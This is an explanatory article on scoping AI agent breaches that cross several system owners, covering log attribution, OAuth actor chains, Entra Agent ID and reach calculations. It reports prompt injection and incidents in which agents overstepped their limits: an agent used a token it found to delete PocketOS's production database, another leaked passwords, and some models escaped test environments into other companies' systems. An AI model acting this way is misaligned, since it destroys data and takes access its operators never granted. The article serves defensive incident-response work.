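# Blast-radius analysis of AI agent breaches that cross several system owners

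## What responders must establish after an agent breach

Blast-radius analysis is the part of a security investigation that determines which data an intruder or a faulty program read, what it changed, and what happened elsewhere as a result. It is harder when an AI agent caused the breach and the systems it touched belong to different teams or companies, because each owner holds only its own part of the evidence.

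An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as database queries, shell commands or web requests, over many steps. The model itself only produces text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls the ordinary software around the model "scaffolding". When the model writes a request, such as one to look up an order, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model finishes or somebody stops it. Some agent systems contain several sub-agents, and companies may deploy them with little or no human oversight.

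A tool that accesses another system needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that the system accepts as proof of identity. The people who set up the agent usually supply one. They may give it a service account, which is a non-human account that several programs often share, or a user may delegate access so that the agent can act on their behalf. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends having a separate process hold the credential and add it to each request, so that the model never receives it, though the agent still chooses what to request. An agent can also read a file containing a credential that nobody meant it to have.

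The system owner is the team or company responsible for running one system, granting access to it and keeping its logs. According to NIST's *RMF Resources for New System Owners* (2026), the owner typically decides who gets access and with what privileges. An agent that reads tickets, queries orders and opens files in three separately owned systems depends on the decisions of all three owners, but it may be that none of them approved the combined access.

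Split ownership caused trouble well before agents. In the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, as Nuth (2026), in *Understanding the Blast Radius*, retells them, the attackers started inside organisations' own networks and moved from there into their cloud accounts. Tools that watched the cloud missed where the attackers had come from, and tools on the internal network missed where they went. (Nuth works for Tenable, which sells a product meant to close that gap.)

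### Three kinds of breach

An agent can do the same damage for different reasons, and the reason changes what responders have to look for.

Sometimes an attacker steers the agent, usually through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read while working. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as carriers. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable sign of which sentences it should obey. The agent then carries out the planted instructions with its user's privileges and, as McKerchar points out, the user never sees the attack.

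McKerchar calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are research demonstrations, though he also cites an April 2026 Google study that found injections on public web pages and a 32% rise in malicious attempts over about three months. That description is becoming less accurate, since criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The party planting the text may also be a legitimate company. Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure, and has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Responders also can't rule out injection just because the agent runs on a recent model. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built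 on business workflows by the security vendor PromptArmor, attacks succeed against frontier models from every provider.

In other cases there is no attacker, and the agent errs within its permissions. One agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Another deleted 48,000 files after mishandling junctions, which are Windows links that make one folder appear inside another, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Cyera's vendor study *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved, which shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. These errors are hard to find in logs because the agent was authorized to issue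 each command. McKerchar makes the same point about monitoring software on the machine itself, because nothing about the command is malicious when an agent on a legitimate job deletes the wrong directory.

The remaining possibility is that the agent exceeds its permissions. This happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. A coding agent doing routine work in the company's test environment ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it searched the code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the production database and the backups stored alongside it in one call to the hosting provider Railway, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. This took nine seconds, and the last usable backup was three months old. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Its founder, Crane, said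 in a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company had no idea that "the same token had blanket authority across the entire Railway GraphQL API".

Agents have also broken into other companies' systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' live systems. One of these incidents had gone unnoticed for months, so responders can't assume that a breach began shortly before it was noticed.

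"Permission" can mean what a system allows or what an agent was assigned to do. The PocketOS agent had permission in the technical sense, because Railway's software accepted the token and allowed the deletion, but it exceeded its assignment. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports a borderline case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's stored variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The computer allowed the assistant to read the variables, although nobody had asked it to.

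To scope a breach, responders need to establish which credentials the agent used. If it used only the ones its operators issued, the permissions on those credentials limit the harm it could have done. Once it has obtained another credential, that limit no longer holds, and responders have to work out what the new credential gives access to.

A single breach can combine these causes, as when an attacker's planted text leads an agent to a key it was not supposed to have, so incidents are hard to sort by cause at the outset. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, proposes separate guidance for two categories, AI under attack and AI misuse or malfunction. This split is sensible for writing guidance, but in the first hour responders may not know whether anyone attacked the agent, and they need to know what it touched either way.

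### Reach, confirmed scope and possible scope

Software engineers borrowed the phrase "blast radius" from explosives, where it means the distance from the charge within which the explosion does damage. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which describes how to deliberately break parts of a running system to see whether the rest survives, includes the rule "Minimize Blast Radius." There the phrase refers to the harm that customers feel from an experiment.

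Security writers mostly use "blast radius" as Nuth does, to mean everything an attacker can reach from one compromised asset, whether or not the attacker goes there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents and limits the radius to whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization decision is required. Its size depends on credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools and any service that can act on the agent's behalf. Prompt instructions do not reduce it, because an agent told never to delete anything can still do so if its credential allows deletion.

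So the same phrase can refer to what happened or to what could have happened, and a number attached to it is useless until somebody says which. There are three quantities to keep apart:

- Reach is the set of systems and data the agent could have got to with the access it held or could obtain.
- Confirmed scope is what the records prove the agent read, changed or sent. It is the lower bound.
- Possible scope is the confirmed scope plus everything the records cannot rule out. It is the upper bound.

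Suppose an agent's account can open 100 files. The storage system logs access to 70 of them, and the log shows that the agent opened 12. Logging was off for the other 30. The reach is 100 files and the confirmed scope is 12. Assuming nobody tampered with the log, it rules out 58 files, so the possible scope is 42. Announcing 100 would alarm people whose files the agent never opened, but a company that announces 12 may have to raise the number later.

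Possible scope should never be larger than reach. If a log shows that the agent touched something outside its computed reach, the responders have missed a path and need to compute the reach again. Consequences, however, can spread well past the agent's reach, because a program the agent has no access to may read a record the agent altered and act on it.

### Where scoping falls in incident response

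NIST's SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is the standard US guidance. Of its six functions, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Scoping starts under Detect, where analysts make a first estimate of impact and scope and keep refining it. Most scoping happens under Respond, where analysts establish the sequence of events and which assets each event involved, and estimate the incident's magnitude and check that estimate. Nelson and colleagues describe determining the magnitude as often one of the most challenging parts of incident response, and warn that responders who look only superficially beyond the known targets may underestimate the incident and leave it running elsewhere. Containment, which means stopping further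 harm by halting the agent, revoking credentials or isolating systems, also belongs to Respond and can't wait for the final estimate, but recovery and notification both depend on it.

How well this fits agents is an open question. The guide's example incidents all involve an attacker, so they leave out the agent that errs on its own. Raunak and Cihon asked their workshop whether the existing guidance is sufficient. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's earlier request widely agreed that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

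### The refund agent: an invented example

This hypothetical case uses fixed numbers. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and consults stored files. Four systems are relevant to the case.

| System | Owner | Contents | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing service | Outside vendor; customer support administers it | 20,000 tickets | Yes |
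| Orders database | Database team | 50,000 customer records | Yes |
| File storage | Cloud platform team | 3,000 files | Yes |
| Payment service | Outside company; finance holds the contract | 8,000 refundable payments | None, but one stored file contains a payment key |

At 10:00 the agent opens a ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions. It follows them until 10:40.

An agent may have no access to payments but be able to read a file that holds a key to the payment service. This is the PocketOS situation with an attacker added. If the agent found and used the key, a breach that began with an attacker steering the agent also became one in which the agent exceeded its permissions. Responders can't determine from the access list alone whether that happened.

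Nuth lists what an analyst needs to know when an alert arrives: which account triggered it, what else that account can reach, whether there is a path to production data or the company's internal network, and what would break if someone revoked the credential. Those are good questions for the first few minutes, but the retailer needs to answer others too, including what the intruder did.

1. Which identity did the agent use? Every system records actions under a principal, the person, service or agent in whose name the action appears. The ticketing service, the database and the file storage may each have the same agent under a different name, or under a name it shares with other software.
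2. What could it reach? The three systems it had access to are the easy part. The responders also need to know what the payment key permits, and whether any other file holds something similar.
3. What did it read? Reading leaves the data exactly as it was, so the answer has to come from logs, and some owners may not have logged reads at all.
4. What did it change or send? This covers edited records and replies to tickets, and any refunds it issued if it used the key.
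5. What followed? Other software and other people may have acted on the agent's changes before anybody knew there was a problem, and may still be doing so after 10:40.
6. Who must act? Four of the retailer's teams and two outside companies each control something the response needs. The cloud platform team can remove the file with the key in it, but that does not cancel the key, and cancelling it means going to finance or the payment company. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident. A lead can coordinate the owners, but an org chart that divides responsibility by system may still leave nobody clearly answerable for the agent.

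Responders must first establish which accounts the agent used, because the database team cannot find the agent's queries in its log without an account name to search for.

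## Finding the agent behind the account names in the logs

A program authenticates to a system by presenting a credential for an account. The system then records that account's name next to each action in its audit log. Authentication doesn't reveal that a language model chose the action, so responders have to search for the name of the account whose credential the agent presented.

Suppose that Dana, a support employee at the retailer, started the refund agent that morning. The logs then look like this:

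| System | What the agent authenticates with | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing service | Dana's own token | `dana` |
| Orders database | A service account that an hourly reporting job also uses | `orders-svc` |
| File storage | An identity of its own | `refund-agent` |
| Payment service | The key in the stored file, if it used it | `finance-integration` |

Searching all four logs for `refund-agent` would find only what it did in file storage.

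### What each kind of credential leaves in the log

Of the four account names, `orders-svc` in the orders database is the least useful, because the agent shares it with the reporting job. That job runs on the hour, so one run started at 10:00, just as the agent opened the planted ticket. The database team can list everything `orders-svc` did between 10:00 and 10:40, but can't tell the agent's queries from the job's by account name alone.

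When the agent shares an account with a reporting job, subtracting the job's normal activity is a risky way to find the agent's queries, because the job and someone copying order records would both read them in bulk. The log may also hold the network address of each connection, which separates the two programs if they run on different machines. It may hold a program name too, but the connecting software supplies that name and can set it to anything. If these don't identify the agent, responders have to match individual queries against the agent's own record of its actions. Until they have done so, a query that either program could have made belongs in the possible scope, not the confirmed scope. The shared account also makes containment more disruptive, since disabling it stops the reports.

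NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity by Fisher and Galluzzo, treats shared credentials as an old problem that agents are bringing back. Static API keys, fixed strings that a program sends with each request, have the same problem because any person or program with the key can use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

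In the ticketing service the agent appears as Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The agent has some or all of the user's rights and is "indistinguishable" from the user to any system that receives the token. If Dana was also answering tickets by hand that morning, the vendor's log mixes her work with the agent's. A reader who didn't know about the agent would suspect Dana, or a thief with her password. The service that issued the token may have a record that an agent requested it, but the standard doesn't require one, so responders should ask early whether it exists.

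The same thing happens on a larger scale when an employee runs an agent on their own computer under their own account. The agent can open whatever the employee can. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something.

File storage is the easy case because the agent has its own identity there, but the log still doesn't show on whose behalf the agent was working. If the retailer runs ten copies of the agent under one identity, the log also doesn't show which copy opened a file. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that platforms hosting many agents give each one an identifier that nobody can reassign. If a platform reuses a deleted agent's identifier, the deleted agent's log entries will look to an investigator like the new agent's.

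A separate identity also doesn't show who was directing the agent. In spring 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommended treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the same guidance describes compromised agents that approve payments or take data "while appearing legitimate in audit logs". The log entry for `refund-agent` at 10:20, after it read the attacker's text, looks like the one from 9:50, before it had.

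### Reading a token that names both user and agent

A delegated token would keep both Dana's name and the agent's. It uses OAuth, a widely deployed standard for giving a program limited access to a system without giving it the user's password. An authorization server issues the token, and RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another.

Suppose the retailer had used this for the orders database, and that the refund agent leaves order lookups to a sub-agent called `lookup-agent`.

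1. Dana signs in, and the authorization server issues a token in her name.
2. The refund agent sends the server Dana's token along with its own. It gets back a token that names Dana as the subject and `refund-agent` as the actor.
3. The refund agent passes that token to the sub-agent, which sends it to the server with its own token and asks for one that the orders database will accept.

The last token, once decoded, could contain this:

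```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example",
  "exp": 1789380300,
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "sub": "dana@retailer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "refund-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the authorization server that made the token.
- `aud` is the audience, the system the token is for. File storage should refuse this one.
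- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here comes to 10:05 UTC.
- `scope` is what the token permits, in this case reading orders.
- `sub` is the subject, the person whose rights the token carries.
- The outer `act` is the current actor, the sub-agent making the query.
- The inner `act` is the earlier actor, the refund agent that passed the work on.

When the database authorizes the query, it must use only the top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". A database can therefore follow the standard and still discard the inner name, which connects the query to the agent that read the planted ticket. The standard covers only the token, so the system owner decides what to log. If the database team stores only `sub`, the log shows Dana, as it would under impersonation.

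Adopting token exchange does not by itself give a retailer a token that names both Dana and the agent. The authorization server decides whether to include both names, and if the agent sends Dana's token without its own, the result can only be impersonation, where the new token names Dana but not the agent.

Analysts should also check a second field. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent's name goes in `client_id` and the user's in `sub`. Their draft lists the minimum an audit record must contain, including the agent's identifier, the user or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier for the request. Records with these fields would solve most of the retailer's problem in the database. However, the list has no separate entry for earlier agents in a chain, so a log could meet the minimum by naming `lookup-agent` and Dana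 but still omit `refund-agent`. The draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits actor chains but gives no common rules for preserving or checking them over several exchanges. It proposes six variants, which differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees. One discloses only the current actor, so adopting the proposal would not guarantee that every target's log holds the full chain. Two layers in a chain also don't always mean two agents, since some servers add a layer each time the same agent exchanges a token.

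Token exchange also complicates containment. The exchange doesn't cancel the original token, and revoking that token later may not revoke the new one, because the standard doesn't tightly link the two. If the retailer revokes Dana's original token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. Responders need the authorization server's record of exchanges to find the tokens derived from Dana's.

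### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins. Each organisation using it has a separate directory called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds account types for agents, and Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how they fit together:

- A blueprint is the template for a kind of agent, and it holds the credentials.
- A blueprint principal is the blueprint's local account in each tenant that uses it, and it creates the agents there.
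- An agent identity is the account of one individual agent.
- An agent user is an optional user account attached to an agent identity, for work that needs a mailbox or membership of a Teams channel.

Agent accounts look much like ordinary accounts in Entra's audit log. Creating an agent identity is recorded as "Add service principal", the same event as for an ordinary application's account. Creating an agent user is recorded as "Add user", as it would be for a new employee. According to Microsoft's documentation, any value other than `notAgentic` in the `agentType` field means that an agent was involved. Another field, `blueprintId`, identifies the agent's blueprint. An analyst who fetches the log through Microsoft's Graph API has to add a particular header to the request, or two of the `agentType` values, including the one for agent users, won't be returned.

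According to Microsoft's FAQ for the product, audit logs don't distinguish agents "by default". The FAQ recommends looking up each account's object ID to find out what the account is. It doesn't mention `agentType`, so a team that reads only the FAQ may do unnecessary work. The Graph activity logs are harder to use because they record an agent identity as an application and an agent user as a user. Analysts have to combine them with the sign-in logs to tell which accounts belong to agents.

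The credential is the more serious problem. Only the blueprint can hold one, so an agent signs in through two exchanges. Its software first presents the blueprint's secret, names the agent identity it will use, and receives a token for the blueprint principal. It then exchanges that token for one for the agent identity, which it uses at the target system.

This design prevents an attacker from taking over one agent by attaching a new password to its account. But anyone with the blueprint's credential can sign in as any agent made from that blueprint by naming that agent's identity in the first exchange. Datadog Security Labs puts the number of agent identities exposed this way at up to 250 per tenant. The number can be higher because Microsoft applies the limit to outside management platforms that act under their own permissions, and exempts its own agent platforms, Copilot Studio and Foundry.

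The exposure also crosses company lines. A software vendor can publish a blueprint from which its customers create agents in their own tenants. A secret added to that blueprint in the vendor's tenant then gives access to the agents in every customer's tenant. Datadog Security Labs compares this to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which the compromise of an application registered in one tenant led to elevated privileges in another. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, bases the finding on how sign-in works and doesn't report an actual theft of a blueprint credential. The sign-in steps are enough to show that the exposure exists, but not how often anyone will exploit it.

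A log entry naming an agent identity therefore doesn't prove that the agent made the request, because another program with the blueprint's credential could have produced the same entry. If the credential may have leaked, responders should find every identity with the same `blueprintId` and treat them all as suspect. A customer can find these identities in its own tenant, but it needs the vendor's help to learn who added a secret to the blueprint.

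Deleting the blueprint or the agent identity leaves any agent users behind. They can no longer sign in, but the directory doesn't show them as disabled or deleted, so a responder may mistake one for a live account.

### Where the standards stand

NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its aims include telling agents apart from people, tying each agent to the user it works for, and linking logged actions to the agent's identity. The first effort focuses on agents inside a company and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help a company identify somebody else's agent that had broken in.

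The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in the November conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The draft project description had not yet been released, and the practice guide that the project is supposed to produce is further off.

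The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, has moved a little further. Its working group on identity for software workloads, WIMSE, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September had replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group is working on the text, which can still change and isn't a standard. The draft also depends on other unfinished work. In July, according to the IETF's minutes, the group was still revising the format of the credential a workload uses to prove its identity, and hoped to finish before November. The proposals on actor chains and on identifiers for hosted agents are at an earlier stage, as drafts submitted by individuals.

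A retailer can stop sharing `orders-svc` between the agent and the reporting job without waiting for any of this, because databases have supported separate accounts for decades. With separate accounts, the database team could have answered its first question.

### Where attribution breaks

Separate accounts don't help once an agent passes its token to another program. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If the refund agent gives its token to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent uses it directly instead of exchanging it, the database logs the sub-agent's actions under the refund agent's name. A tool that forwards the agent's token to a service behind it causes the same problem, and Kasselman and colleagues call that an anti-pattern too. Binding the token to a cryptographic key partly solves this, because a program then has to prove it holds the key before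 the token works, but only if the agent doesn't share the key as well.

An agent is harder to trace when it uses credentials it found, because they belong to somebody else. If the refund agent used the payment key, the payment company's log shows `finance-integration`, the name finance gave the key when it set up the connection. A search there for `refund-agent` returns nothing, and a hurried responder could take that as proof that the agent never used the payment system. The Hugging Face intruder harvested cloud and cluster credentials and moved between systems while "technically authenticated" (Laurie, 2026, *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security*).

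An agent with enough privileges can also create credentials by adding a user, issuing itself a key or starting another agent. Its later actions appear under a name that didn't exist when the breach began. The log entry that records this step may be the only link between the old name and the new one.

An agent's name may be lost when its request passes from one company to another. Many companies route outgoing requests through a gateway, which ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one. If the agent proved its identity only through the first connection, the receiving company can identify only the gateway. A name that gets through may not be unique, since two companies can each have a `refund-agent`. Jones and colleagues note that identifying an actor may require both the issuer and the name, but the inner `act` fields in the token above hold only names. McGuinness (2026), in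 *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that current standards offer no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is an agent, a person or something else.

Some of this loss is deliberate. Kasselman and colleagues require that exchanges between companies disclose only what the other side needs for its access decision, and RFC 8693 suggests that a token may carry a pseudonym in place of the user's name. This protects Dana's privacy, but an outside company can have a complete log and still not know who Dana is. Only the retailer's authorization server can match the pseudonym to Dana.

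Because one identity can lead to another, responders have to build the list of names in rounds. The retailer starts with `refund-agent`, `dana` and `orders-svc`. For each name, it looks for files the agent could have opened that contain credentials, and for accounts, keys or tokens created under that name. It adds whatever it finds to the list, with the earliest time the agent could have used it, and searches again until it finds nothing new. The payment key goes on the list unless the file storage log shows that the agent didn't open the file containing it. The permissions behind every name on the list count towards what the agent could have reached, whether or not it used that name.

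## Computing what the agent could have reached

Once responders have a list of the names the agent used or could have used, they need to find out what each name gives access to. They can start before any owner has searched a log, because reach depends on permissions and on where people have stored credentials. Logs can't supply the answer, because privilege that a program never exercises appears in no log (*Ajar*, 2026).

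Security engineers compute an agent's reach using a graph, in which arrows (edges) join points (nodes) that represent credentials, systems and data stores. Some edges run from a credential to a system it opens, and others run from a system to a credential it contains. The agent could have reached anything that a chain of edges leads to from the credentials it started with.

### The iteration

1. Start with the credentials the agent held.
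2. Add every system that those credentials open.
3. Add every credential the agent could read in those systems.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round adds no credential.

Write $C_n$ for the credentials and $S_n$ for the systems after round $n$. $C_0$ holds the starting credentials and $S_0$ is empty. Then

$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \text{opens}(C_n), \qquad C_{n+1} = C_n \cup \text{readable}(S_{n+1})$$

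and the reach is $S_{n+1}$ at the first round where $C_{n+1} = C_n$.

The loop must end because the sets only grow and the graph contains a finite number of credentials. Every round except the last adds at least one credential, so if the graph contains $m$ credentials that the agent didn't hold at the start, the loop takes at most $m+1$ rounds. Large networks are manageable too. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) reports that MulVAL, a long-established tool that derives attack routes from logical rules, runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

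This argument assumes a fixed graph. An agent that can create accounts or grant permissions can add to the graph, which makes the problem much harder. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally difficult to decide whether a user can ever acquire a given right, unless the system restricts how rights may change. Responders can avoid this difficulty by overestimating the agent's reach. If the agent could create accounts, they count everything that the most powerful of those accounts could access.

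For the refund agent the loop takes two rounds:

| Round | Credentials used | Systems opened | Items added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's token, `orders-svc`, `refund-agent` | Ticketing, orders, file storage | 20,000 tickets, 50,000 customer records, 3,000 files | 73,000 |
| 2 | Payment key from file storage | Payment service | 8,000 refundable payments | 81,000 |

The loop stops at round 2 because no further credential turns up. This assumes that somebody has searched all the tickets, records and files for credentials and found only the payment key. Searching file storage alone isn't enough, because people paste passwords into support tickets. The total combines different kinds of records, such as tickets, orders and payments, and one customer may have all three, so it shouldn't go into a notice as "81,000 customers affected".

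Each node should cover no more than a single permission gives access to. If `refund-agent` could open only one folder, file storage needs a node for each folder, and the payment key was reachable only if it was in the folder the agent could open. Sharing an account widens the agent's reach. A refund needs only one customer's order, but `orders-svc` is shared with the reporting job, which needs all 50,000 records, so the agent could reach them all.

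Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, write the loop as a single formula that suits large networks:

$$r_{t+1} = T(r_t + B\,r_t)$$

The column $r_t$ has a 1 for each machine the attacker has reached after $t$ steps and a 0 for the rest. $B$ is a table of which machines lead to which. In their model, two machines are connected if some user can log in to both. $T$ reduces any number above 1 to 1. For the retailer, $B$ has a single 1, for the step from file storage to payments. If the entries stand for tickets, orders, files and payments, in that order, the column starts as $(1,1,1,0)$ and becomes $(1,1,1,1)$. Another step gives $(1,1,1,2)$, which $T$ turns back into $(1,1,1,1)$. The calculation is finished because the column has stopped changing.

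Sub-agents may not need a separate calculation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when each agent in a chain passes on no more authority than it has, a sub-agent's maximum blast radius lies inside its parent's. The retailer could then treat everything `lookup-agent` could reach as already counted under `refund-agent`. This doesn't hold if the sub-agent has its own account or runs on a machine holding files that the parent couldn't read.

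### Time limits, permissions and network rules

An edge may exist only at certain times, for certain operations or from certain places. The next table changes one fact about the retailer at a time. The first row assumes that every credential allows both reading and changing data.

| Change to the example | Items the agent could read | Items it could change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81,000 | 81,000 |
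| Database and storage accounts are read-only | 81,000 | 28,000 |
| Payment service accepts requests only from finance's servers | 73,000 | 73,000 |
| Somebody uploaded the key file at 10:25 | 81,000, payments only from 10:25 | 81,000, payments only from 10:25 |
| Somebody uploaded the key file at 10:45 | 73,000 | 73,000 |

Read-only rights prevent the agent from changing the 53,000 customer records and files, but they don't protect the payments, because the agent can get the key just by reading the key file, and the key has its own permissions.

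MulVAL treats network rules as conditions on an edge. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) gives an example in which someone on one machine can reach another only if the access controls on both the machine and the network allow the connection. The effect of a rule depends on where it applies. If the payment service refuses connections from everything except finance's servers, neither the agent nor anyone it sends the key to can use it. If the retailer has only blocked the agent's own machine from contacting the payment service, the agent could put the key in a reply to the attacker's ticket and the attacker could use it from their own machine, so the payment service should stay in the calculation.

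For the same reason, the window for the payment service closes when somebody revokes the key, which may be well after the agent stopped at 10:40.

In a densely connected network, time limits may not help much. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied the accounts and machines of one very large organisation. To favour the defender, it assumed that an attacker could use a login only at the moment it happened and that no login recurred. In the median case, an attacker starting from 100 randomly chosen machines could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

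### What to investigate first

The number of records is a poor guide to where to start, because it puts the orders database ahead of the payment service. Weights can correct this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. These weights leave out confidentiality, so the retailer adds a sensitivity from 1 to 3 of its own choosing and multiplies the two. With read-only accounts for the database and storage, the result is:

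| System | Items | Strongest right | Weight | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 8,000 | Issue refunds | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ticketing service | 20,000 | Reply to tickets | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Orders database | 50,000 | Read | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| File storage | 3,000 | Read | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Payments now rank first, but file storage is wrongly ranked last. The only known route to the payments runs through a file in that storage. Whether the agent opened that file is probably the most useful single fact in the investigation, and it's quick to check. A team should look at the systems that lead to a high-scoring one before working down the list.

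The scores are only as good as the judgements behind them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa designed their scores to steer agents towards less powerful tools, and say that the resulting cost is not a probability of compromise or an estimate of loss.

Parisel's measure is more directly about crossing between owners. It scores the distance between two actions as

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth, in the organisation's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ runs from 1 to 2 with sensitivity. If file storage and payments have only the whole company in common, $D$ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. Two stores within the same top-level division have a $D$ of at least 1 and score at most 0.25, however sensitive they are. This would flag the retailer's storage-to-payments route as one that needs two teams in the room. However, the measure ignores what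 the agent does at each end, so reading a record and deleting it have a distance of zero.

Other methods use probabilities. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) multiplies the chances of success at each step of a route, then combines the results across routes. A route with two steps, with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, has a 0.2 chance of success. With two independent routes of 0.2 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. These probabilities help a company decide what to fix before a breach. After a breach, a low probability is a reason to investigate a system later than others, but the system still counts as one the agent could have reached.

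### Attack-path tools

A company may already own software that can do most of this analysis. Attack-path tools collect permissions from many systems and search them for chains that lead to valuable targets.

The idea became established with Heat-ray. Dunagan and colleagues described the "identity snowball", in which an attacker takes over one machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeats. Their graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges. Of 1,000 machines they sampled, 981 could each lead to the takeover of more than 1,000 others. After ten rounds of removing the most important edges, that number fell to 41. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces this work through to BloodHound, a widely used tool, and describes attack-graph analysis as standard practice in enterprise security.

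These tools include edges that a search for stored credentials would miss. In an example from Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, an account in a company's development area has no rights in production. It can, however, edit a small program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, which can reach production. No policy gives development access to production, and the account never has to read a password. (Kohler works for SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound's enterprise version.)

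Agents add another such edge. Someone who builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can connect it to other services using their own credentials. An employee who has few permissions but is allowed to use the agent can then reach what the builder can reach, as Shamir (2026) explains in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*. Each setting may look reasonable to the team that reviews it.

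Responders should find out what their tool leaves out before relying on its results. BloodHound's extension for Entra agents omits relationships that SpecterOps can't yet validate, including some kinds of shared connection, and its collector doesn't read credentials. It would probably miss a payment key pasted into an ordinary file, so the retailer would also need to run a secret scanner.

Microsoft offers a "blast radius" graph in its Defender portal and describes it as an approximation. The graph follows at most seven steps from the starting point, and only three where a route mixes cloud and internal systems. It looks for routes to targets the organisation has marked as critical, so it can't produce a full list of what an agent could reach. It also hides any path containing something the viewer isn't allowed to see. In a company that divides access by system, two analysts could get different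 graphs for the same incident, so somebody with access to every system should run it.

Asking an AI model to do the whole calculation is risky. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested coding agents on cloud investigations, including blast-radius questions, and found that they tended to inspect part of a large population and generalise from it. Where the agents disclosed a sample, it was about forty resources of each type. A sample of that size could easily miss the one file in 3,000 that contains a key.

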